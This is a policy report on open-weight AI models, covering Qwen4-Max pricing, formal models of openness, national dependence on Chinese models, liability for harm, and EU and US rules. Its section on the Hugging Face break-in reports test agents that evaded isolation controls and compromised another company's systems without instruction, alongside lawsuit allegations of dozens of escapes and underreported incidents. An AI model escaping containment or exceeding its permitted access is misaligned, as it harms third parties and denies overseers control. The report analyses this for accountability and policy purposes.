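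A developer's reasons for publishing weights can weaken as its models improve. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company said it would soon make smaller versions available. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with public weights, so the Qwen4-Max launch was a return to Alibaba's earlier practice after one open release.

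Access to Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The Korean post puts the input price 25% below that of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba did not close the model to charge more per token. The launch announcement did not mention releasing the Max weights, so the reason can only be inferred. Alibaba may have wanted to keep other hosts from selling its best model. It may also have worried about misuse, since it removed data meant to improve attack skills, or about Chinese export rules then in draft. Meta has also pulled back, publishing Llama weights through 2025 but releasing Muse Spark without weights in April 2026.

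### Two formal models of openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, explains how a developer might combine price and openness to keep a customer. In the November 2026 version, an incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, where openness covers tools and documentation as well as weights. A deployer then adapts the model for an application. In a second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the deployer picks whichever model is more profitable.

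Let *Q* be the deployer's effort in the first period, *o* the incumbent's openness, and *k* the strength of the learning that is useful only with the incumbent's model. Adaptation in the first period costs *cQ*²/(1 + *o*), where *c* is a constant, so openness lowers this cost. In the second period, the deployer's experience divides the cost of staying with the incumbent by 1 + *kQ*. But the incumbent's published tools and information are also useful with the entrant's model, so they divide the cost of switching by 1 + *o*. The deployer stays if *kQ* is at least *o*.

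The incumbent has three strategies. It can *harvest*, choosing full openness and a high fee and accepting that the deployer will leave. It can *defend*, keeping the high fee but limiting openness so that the deployer stays. Or it can *dominate*, charging a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay despite greater openness. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one of their examples, with fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

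| Strength of learning (*k*) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | First-period effort | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Incumbent |

Openness first falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, which is why a law that requires full openness can backfire. At *k* = 0.25, full openness would make the deployer leave even at the low fee, so the incumbent would harvest instead and charge 2.5. First-period effort would drop from 5.14 to 3.13.

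Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the loss in the first period exceeds the later gain from easier adaptation of the entrant's model. That doesn't happen in this example, where the law would increase total welfare (the combined gains of the users, the deployer and both developers) by about 6%. The trap is a possibility that regulators can check for, and it can disappear if deployers can take their experience to another model. A subsidy for using AI can also backfire, because the incumbent may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and restrict openness.

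The model assumes that the incumbent alone sets the price of its service. If the weights were downloadable, other hosts could undercut the incumbent's high fee, so harvesting would be hard to sustain. Alibaba's low price and partial openness resemble the *dominate* strategy, but Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI model's quality affects the decision to open it. A *generalist* has a model with a given starting performance and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *specialist* then improves the model, and the two share the revenue. The more open the model is, the less the specialist pays to improve it and the more it pays to run it. The generalist gives up revenue but spends less on running the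 model and gains a better reputation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the generalist and the specialist split the revenue from a closed model equally, running it costs 10% of revenue, and the reputation from full openness is worth 80% of final performance. If the model is almost closed, the specialist barely improves it, and the generalist earns 0.5*a* − 0.1*a* = 0.4*a*. If it is fully open, the specialist raises performance by 0.45, and the generalist earns 0.8(*a* + 0.45) minus a release cost of *a*, or 0.36 − 0.2*a*. The two payoffs are equal at *a* = 0.6, so the generalist opens a model below that level and closes one above it. Qiu and colleagues find the same pattern in practice.

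They then add a regulator that penalizes models below some threshold of openness. In the example, if only full openness avoids the penalty, the generalist earns 0.40 from a closed model with *a* = 1 and 0.16 from an open one, so a penalty above 0.24 would persuade it to open the model. With *a* = 2, full openness would lose money, and a penalty above 0.8 would lead the generalist to release nothing. A regulator that wants more openness therefore has to consider how good the model is. But the theory has no rival developer or competing hosts, so it can't predict how openness would affect prices.

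### Who still holds power after the weights are public

Open weights spread the power to use and adapt a model, but even models much smaller than Kimi K3 can be expensive to run. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* puts the cost of a machine that can run a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights at about $15,000 a month. At OpenRouter's 2025 average prices, the same money would buy about 8 billion tokens from closed models or 65 billion from open ones. A customer that needs fewer tokens than that will usually save money by paying a host, so it will depend on that host even though it could download the weights for free.

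A customer using an open-weight model can move to another host that offers the same model, but this protection weakens if the hosts all rent their chips from a few cloud companies, which can raise prices for everyone. When a developer gives its model away, some of the developer's bargaining power may pass to those cloud companies.

Use is concentrated too. On the Chinese service that Li and colleagues studied, five families of open models accounted for 87.4% of demand, and the largest accounted for 32%. Anyone may adapt those models, but only a few companies decide what the next versions will be like. A deployer with millions of users can also learn from their corrections, while a newcomer with the same weights has no comparable usage data.

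A free model may reduce the number of developers. A start-up that has to recover its training costs cannot match the prices of a company that gives its model away to sell cloud services or has government support. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support and offer prices that American developers struggle to match. If competitors leave the market, the survivors can publish less or charge more. For now, customers benefit from the low prices, and new companies can still enter the market by hosting or adapting existing models.

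### National dependence

Countries face the same hold-up problem as the insurer, and governments can intervene on either side. After the US directive against foreign users of Anthropic's best models, Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin (quoted in Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

However, countries that made this choice would still depend on China for the next version. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would just exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Dependence on a hosted model is more severe, since it can stop working overnight, while a downloaded model becomes outdated gradually. In fast-moving fields like hacking and cyber defence, though, a downloaded model could become outdated within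 months.

That risk became more concrete in 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through APIs.

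CNAS responded that month with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay on what this means for countries that want control over their own AI. It called the draft a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open weights. If the rules take effect as drafted, foreign customers may be able to use the best Chinese models only on computers that a Chinese company controls. They would then depend on that company in the way they had chosen open weights to avoid.

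American critics think China intended this dependence from the start. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei and argues that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and controls the resulting dependency. The House committees make the same comparison and note that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

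The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Replacing a model does not involve replacing equipment on masts, and a company that has kept its software portable can change models fairly cheaply. But the committees point out that an adapted and renamed model can end up in products whose owners don't know its origin, and that replacing it can take months. A country's dependence will also vary with what it buys along with the weights. A country that takes only the weights and runs them on machines it controls can keep using them if relations break down, whereas one that also moves its data and software onto a Chinese cloud gives its supplier much the same power as an API provider has.

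## Who pays when a released model causes harm

Cheap open models benefit the companies that use them, but a release can also harm people who never dealt with those companies. A victim who wants compensation has to find someone who is both legally responsible and able to pay. The difficulty depends largely on how the developer released the model.

### From the victim back to the developer

Suppose a security consultant uses an AI agent to test a client's network. The agent attacks the wrong network and shuts down a hospital, which loses $10 million. The hospital would first sue the consultant for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A consultant who left the agent unattended would probably lose the case. But if the consultant's business owns only $500,000, the hospital recovers at most 5% of its loss.

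The hospital would then consider claims against the companies behind the consultant. The deployer sold the agent and could have limited which networks it could attack. The host ran the model and may have had records of the attack while it was happening. An adapter may have trained the model to stop asking for confirmation, and the developer trained the original model. The hospital could sue any of them for negligence. It could also sue under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

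Causation gets harder to prove with each step away from the consultant, and harder still if a criminal attacked the hospital on purpose. The developer would argue that the criminal's decision caused the loss. American courts often accept this argument, but not when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock may have to pay for a burglary. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own tests showed that its model could carry out attacks will struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. This could discourage developers from testing thoroughly.

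| Arrangement | Can the victim find the user? | Who else could have prevented the harm? | Who can probably pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, the developer is the user | Nobody | The developer |
| Hosted application or API | Usually, through the provider's records, unless the account was stolen | The provider and any deployer | The provider |
| Vetted access | Usually | The provider and the user's employer | The provider and often the employer |
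| Gated download | Perhaps, if each copy carries a mark | The approved recipient, and the developer before the handover | A large recipient or the developer |
| Open weights on a commercial host | Perhaps, through the host's records | The host, adapter and deployer, and the developer before release | The host, if it is large, or the developer |
| Open weights on a private machine | Often not | Any adapter, and the developer before release | Often only the developer |

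Tse and colleagues point out that with open weights, the developer cannot trace misuse to its source either. Suing the developer might get the hospital some money, but it would not identify the attacker.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Coase had shown that the law's choice of who bears a loss matters when people cannot easily bargain. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. If that party expects to pay for the harm, it has a reason to look for cheap precautions and take them.

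The least-cost avoider differs from one AI harm to another. Only the developer can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, and doing so once affects every later copy. But the consultant, unlike the developer, knows which network the client owns. A hosting platform can remove a dangerous derivative with less effort than thousands of users would need to check it themselves. Sometimes the victim is best placed to prevent the harm, as when a hospital has ignored a free security update for a year.

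An API provider can add a filter at any time, so it may remain the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost, for as long as it offers the model. A developer that publishes weights has to take almost all its inexpensive precautions before releasing them.

### A worthwhile safeguard that nobody buys

Suppose the consultant's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 million loss. A system that restricts the agent to approved networks costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%. This reduces the expected annual loss by $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000, so society saves $30,000 a year after the cost of the system.

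The consultant, however, cannot lose more than the $0.5 million it owns. The safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $4,000, from $5,000 to $1,000, so it will not spend $50,000 on it. The consultant would need $6.25 million in assets before the safeguard was worth its cost. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who cannot pay what a court would order is judgment-proof, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful.

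The next table shows who would buy the safeguard under different rules. It assumes that the developer has ample money and could install the same safeguard at the same price. Strict liability means having to pay for harm you cause, even if you weren't careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for anyone the tiger hurts.

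| Rule | Buyer's yearly saving from the safeguard | Does anyone buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | $0 | No |
| User strictly liable | $4,000 | No |
| User liable only for negligence | $5,000 | No |
| User strictly liable, with compulsory full insurance | $80,000, if the premium reflects the safeguard | The user |
| Developer strictly liable | $80,000 | The developer |
| Developer liable only for negligence | $100,000 | The developer |
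| User pays what it can and the developer pays the rest | $76,000 for the developer | The developer |
| A fund pays, out of a flat charge | $0 | No |

Buying the safeguard saves a developer the most under a negligence rule, because a developer that buys it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, even if the remaining 0.2% risk leads to harm. Victims bear the remaining $20,000 of expected harm. A negligence rule can therefore lead a developer to buy the right safeguard but still let it offer the model too widely, because its profits do not reflect that remaining harm.

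These figures also assume that victims can always prove whose model was involved. If proof is uncertain, a strictly liable developer buys the safeguard only when the chance of proof exceeds 62.5% ($50,000 divided by $80,000). An API provider's logs might make proof that likely, but it could be far less likely when someone runs the weights on a private machine.

### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

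Standard open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. The disclaimer may protect the developer against claims by a company that downloaded its model, but it gives no protection against claims by a third party, such as a hospital, that never accepted the licence.

Companies can also shift losses through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. An API provider might require the consultant to indemnify it for any harm the agent does. But the consultant's promise to cover $10 million is worth only $0.5 million, much less than the same promise from a large deployer, so the provider still needs to prevent the harm or charge for the risk.

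Insurance can cover the gap between what a user owns and what it might owe. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would charge the consultant about $100,000 a year without it and $20,000 with it, ignoring overheads, so the consultant would install it. The insurance has to be compulsory because the consultant would otherwise prefer to go uninsured and risk losing its $0.5 million. The insurer also has to check that the safeguard stays switched on.

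Losses are harder to insure when many customers use the same model. If 1,000 consultants each have an independent 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer can expect about ten losses in a typical year, totaling $100 million. If they all use one model with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail at once, once in a century, at a cost of $10 billion. The yearly average is the same, but an insurer with enough reserves for the first case could go bankrupt in the second. Tse and colleagues warn of such linked failures when many applications depend on a few open models.

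### A liability without a price

An API provider that had to pay for the consultant's accidents could add $70,000 to the yearly bill, $50,000 for the safeguard and $20,000 for the remaining risk. If the agent was worth less than that to the consultant, the consultant would stop using it, which is the right result. A developer of open weights has no yearly bill to raise. It earns nothing from most downloads, doesn't know the consultant exists and can't make the consultant run the safeguard.

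One argument against liability is that it would end valuable free releases. Suppose 1,000 consultants download a free model, each gains $150,000 a year from it, and none installs the safeguard. Together they gain $150 million and cause $100 million of expected harm, so the release has a net value of $50 million a year. A developer that had to pay for the harm would owe $100 million and earn nothing, so it would not publish. But if each consultant gained only $60,000, the same rule would stop a release that did more harm than good. The developer's own accounts would look the same in both cases, because it pays for the harm and receives none of the gain.

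Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that open developers make themselves easier to sue by documenting their models. A closed developer can keep the same information as a trade secret, so heavy liability may discourage transparency. They want open developers to face no more liability than closed ones, with protection for small organisations in proportion to their resources. They also propose a "duty to inquire" for users, who would have to read a model's published warnings and investigate further before using it in risky ways.

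Equal treatment is hard to define, though. An API provider can routinely meet a duty to monitor users, but a developer that has published its weights cannot. Excusing the developer from every duty it can no longer perform would reward it for giving up control. It makes more sense to judge the developer by what it could have done before publishing. The objection about free releases is also much stronger for a university group than for Alibaba, which sells cloud services alongside its free models and could use that income to pay for some of the harm.

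### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It applies to software, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it online. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). If a country is late, victims generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Models that reached the EU market before the deadline, such as Kimi K3, seem to remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

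The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so publishing weights for free does not automatically exempt a developer. A research group such as LLM-jp would probably qualify. Alibaba probably would not, because free supply can still be commercial. A restrictive licence might also disqualify a model, since the exemption assumes that users may freely use, change and share the software. If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, that company is liable for the software's defects, not the non-commercial developer.

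It is uncertain whether weights alone count as a product. The directive does not treat information, including "mere source code", as a product, and a developer might argue that a file of weights is only information until someone adds the software to run it.

Many victims will get nothing from these rules. Only natural persons can claim, so an injured patient could, but the hospital could not. The rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, such as savings that a fraudster steals. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive bars companies from disclaiming the liability it creates, but that liability does not extend to purely financial loss.

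If a product was defective, the company's liability does not shrink because a criminal contributed to the harm. This clearly helps a patient whose medical device fails because a hacker exploited a flaw in it. It may not help a patient harmed when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital, because the model did what its user wanted. The patient would have to persuade a court that the public has a right to expect the model to refuse.

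The directive also places more liability on a provider that keeps control of its model. A manufacturer that can still update a product remains liable for defects that appear later, including missing security updates. A developer of open weights can offer a fix and is not liable if the holder does not install it. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the new version, so a person who removes a model's refusals may have to pay.

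The definition of a substantial modification could disadvantage careful developers. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that tests versions of its model with refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen that change. Someone who later removes the refusals could then argue that they never became a manufacturer.

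The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so it will not fill these gaps unless the Commission revives it. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members thought the EU's existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

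### American cases and state laws

The United States has no general statute on who pays for harm from AI, so victims rely mostly on state law. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This was a preliminary ruling, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Kahn lists Character.ai's bankruptcy among the news of October 2026, and a bankrupt AI company may be unable to pay what a court awards to victims.

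OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025, alleging ChatGPT had given him instructions, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging they had hidden serious risks. The complaint refers to two shootings, according to Action News Jax, so the court may have to decide whether a gunman's own choice breaks the chain of causation. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in past cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. These cases all concern hosted services, so they do not test what a developer of open weights owes to a stranger.

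California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by holding developers accountable for other people's modifications, according to Nobel and colleagues, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

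### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known American case involves a model that its developer had not released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

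California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

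The suit rests on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. Depending on what counts as a violation, each defendant could owe up to $200,000 for eighty incidents or up to $2.5 billion for a million misled customers. None of this is ordinary compensation for the victim, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover the cost of the attack.

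Responsibility is unusually easy to trace here because OpenAI was developer, host and user at once. It was also the least-cost avoider, since nobody else could have contained the agents. Even so, under a negligence rule Hugging Face would bear its own losses if OpenAI had taken reasonable care and the agents had escaped anyway. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply the strict liability that American law imposes on activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Courts usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities, so it fits experiments with unrestrained hacking agents better than everyday chatbot use by more than a billion people.

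### Choosing among the remedies

Strict liability works best where the developer runs the model itself, because it can then monitor use, install safeguards and charge for the remaining risk. Stanciuc reports that Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kahn raises the possibility that liability might lead AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a deployer's mistakes may prefer to do the deployer's work itself, which would reduce competition.

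For open weights, a duty of care before release is easier to defend. A court would ask whether the developer tested modified versions, removed dangerous material where it could and warned people adapting the model about what it found. Regulators' safety rules could help courts decide what was reasonable. This approach lets a careful university group publish without fear of unlimited liability, but it leaves some victims without compensation.

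Mandatory insurance could cover some losses that would otherwise go uncompensated. It would work best for deployers and commercial hosts, because governments can identify and inspect them, but anonymous users won't buy a policy. Compensation funds can pay victims even when nobody can find the attacker, and the EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states set up such funds for people harmed by defective products. To encourage safety as well, a fund would have to charge developers more for riskier models, since a flat charge would be the same whether or not a developer had filtered its training data.

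A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it has taken the precautions on a set list. This gives small developers certainty. It also gives developers a strong reason to take the listed precautions, but no reason to take any others. A developer should lose the protection if it knew of a serious danger that the list did not cover. The list would also need frequent revision, because open models' hacking abilities have improved quickly.

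## What governments require and restrict

Victims can sue only after a model has caused harm, but governments can act earlier, for example by requiring tests before a release, ordering a provider to change its service or restricting the chips that developers train on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments permanently lose some of these options.

### Where a government can act

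| Where it acts | API or vetted access | Gated download | Open weights, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Require tests, reports or a licence | The same | Too late for this model |
| The provider | Order a repair, a restriction or a shutdown | Stop new downloads and demand that recipients delete their copies | Reach only the developer's own service and its next model |
| Hosting platforms | The provider is usually the host | Require checks on recipients | Order platforms to remove files, though copies survive |
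| Cloud and chip suppliers | Restrict computing power for training and for serving customers | The same, and for recipients | Restrict large hosts and the training of later models |
| The user | Prosecute, with help from the provider's records | Prosecute recipients it can identify | Prosecute, if it can find the user without such records |

Once Kimi K3's weights were public, even an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline would have shut down only Moonshot's own service. Governments can still exert control through chip and cloud suppliers after publication, but mainly over large operations. Kimi K3 runs on about 14 H200 chips, and a data centre with thousands of customers has no obvious reason to question a rental of that size.

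### The EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed four basic duties on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and did not affect these dates.

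Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses or restrict companies above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence requires some hosts to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption.

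A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but they don't need the Commission's permission to publish.

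Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate is six operations per active weight per training token. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek-R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold, yet DeepSeek reported better scores for V3 on most benchmarks.

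The guidelines also use compute to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The modification must take more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the change. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean further training on about 4.9 trillion tokens. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous will almost never become its provider under this rule.

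Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the Act affects open models mostly before release, through the developer's fear of a fine.

### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reported to the president on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more supportive of open models, citing their value to start-ups, researchers and American influence. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

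States have gone further. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of these models, which release rules usually don't cover. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them.

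### The dispute over Chinese models

Four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the American press reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were also weighing narrower measures, such as limiting government purchases of the models and issuing cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using them.

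US officials could also have used the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, so it is poorly suited to stopping them from downloading a file that is already public.

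On 24 July, more than 50 technology companies backed an open letter against restrictions (eWeek, *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, 2026). The backers included Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, while Anthropic declined to sign, according to Quartz (2026). The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, also wrote to Washington. Tang (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that limits on Chinese models would strengthen the largest American AI companies and give them less reason to cut prices. The newspaper has an interest in making that argument, but the price evidence from OpenRouter supports it.

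Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He opposed a ban because it would stop legitimate American businesses, which are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he pointed out that it could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

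Amodei also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The evidence doesn't settle this, since the one large laboratory trial tested novices with models from 2025. His argument is a good reason to test for biological risks separately from hacking, where defenders can at least use the same model to find and repair flaws.

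David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). He accused Amodei of this in August, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's proposal partly answers the charge because it would exempt less capable models, including those of start-ups and universities. But a start-up that trained an unusually capable model would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

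### What the United States has decided since

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Sacks suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less necessary. Anthropic, for instance, reported that new measures had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning others could extract from Claude.

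Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would place similar limits on the Department of Defense. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote, and Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

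Purchasing rules are much easier to enforce than a general ban, because a contractor that lies to the government risks losing its contracts. Tracing derivatives is harder, since a contractor may not know that a renamed model started as Qwen. The rules could also affect purely commercial products, since a company that sells to both banks and the Pentagon may not want to maintain two versions of its software.

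The alternative is to give American companies other models to use. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. A model's American origin does not by itself prevent misuse, so Beam needs the same tests as a Chinese model.

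### Export controls on weights

A country can control the export of model weights only until someone makes them public. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The rule excluded published weights. American export law generally doesn't cover technology that anyone can obtain and share freely, and a licence requirement would achieve little once foreigners had the weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

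The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first US export control on an AI model, according to Lawfare. It applied to the use of hosted models, although the weights never left Anthropic's computers. It is disputed whether such use is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the argument that access amounts to handing over the model because foreign users could distil it. Under the regulations, however, theoretical or potential access is not a release. The regulations also count showing source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but not showing the machine-readable version of a program, which weights resemble more closely.

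The government might do better by controlling a model's answers. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain equipment and software, including tools for cyberattacks. According to a second Lawfare analysis, that information arguably includes a model's output. That reading would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not cutting off every foreign user unless Anthropic's filters failed.

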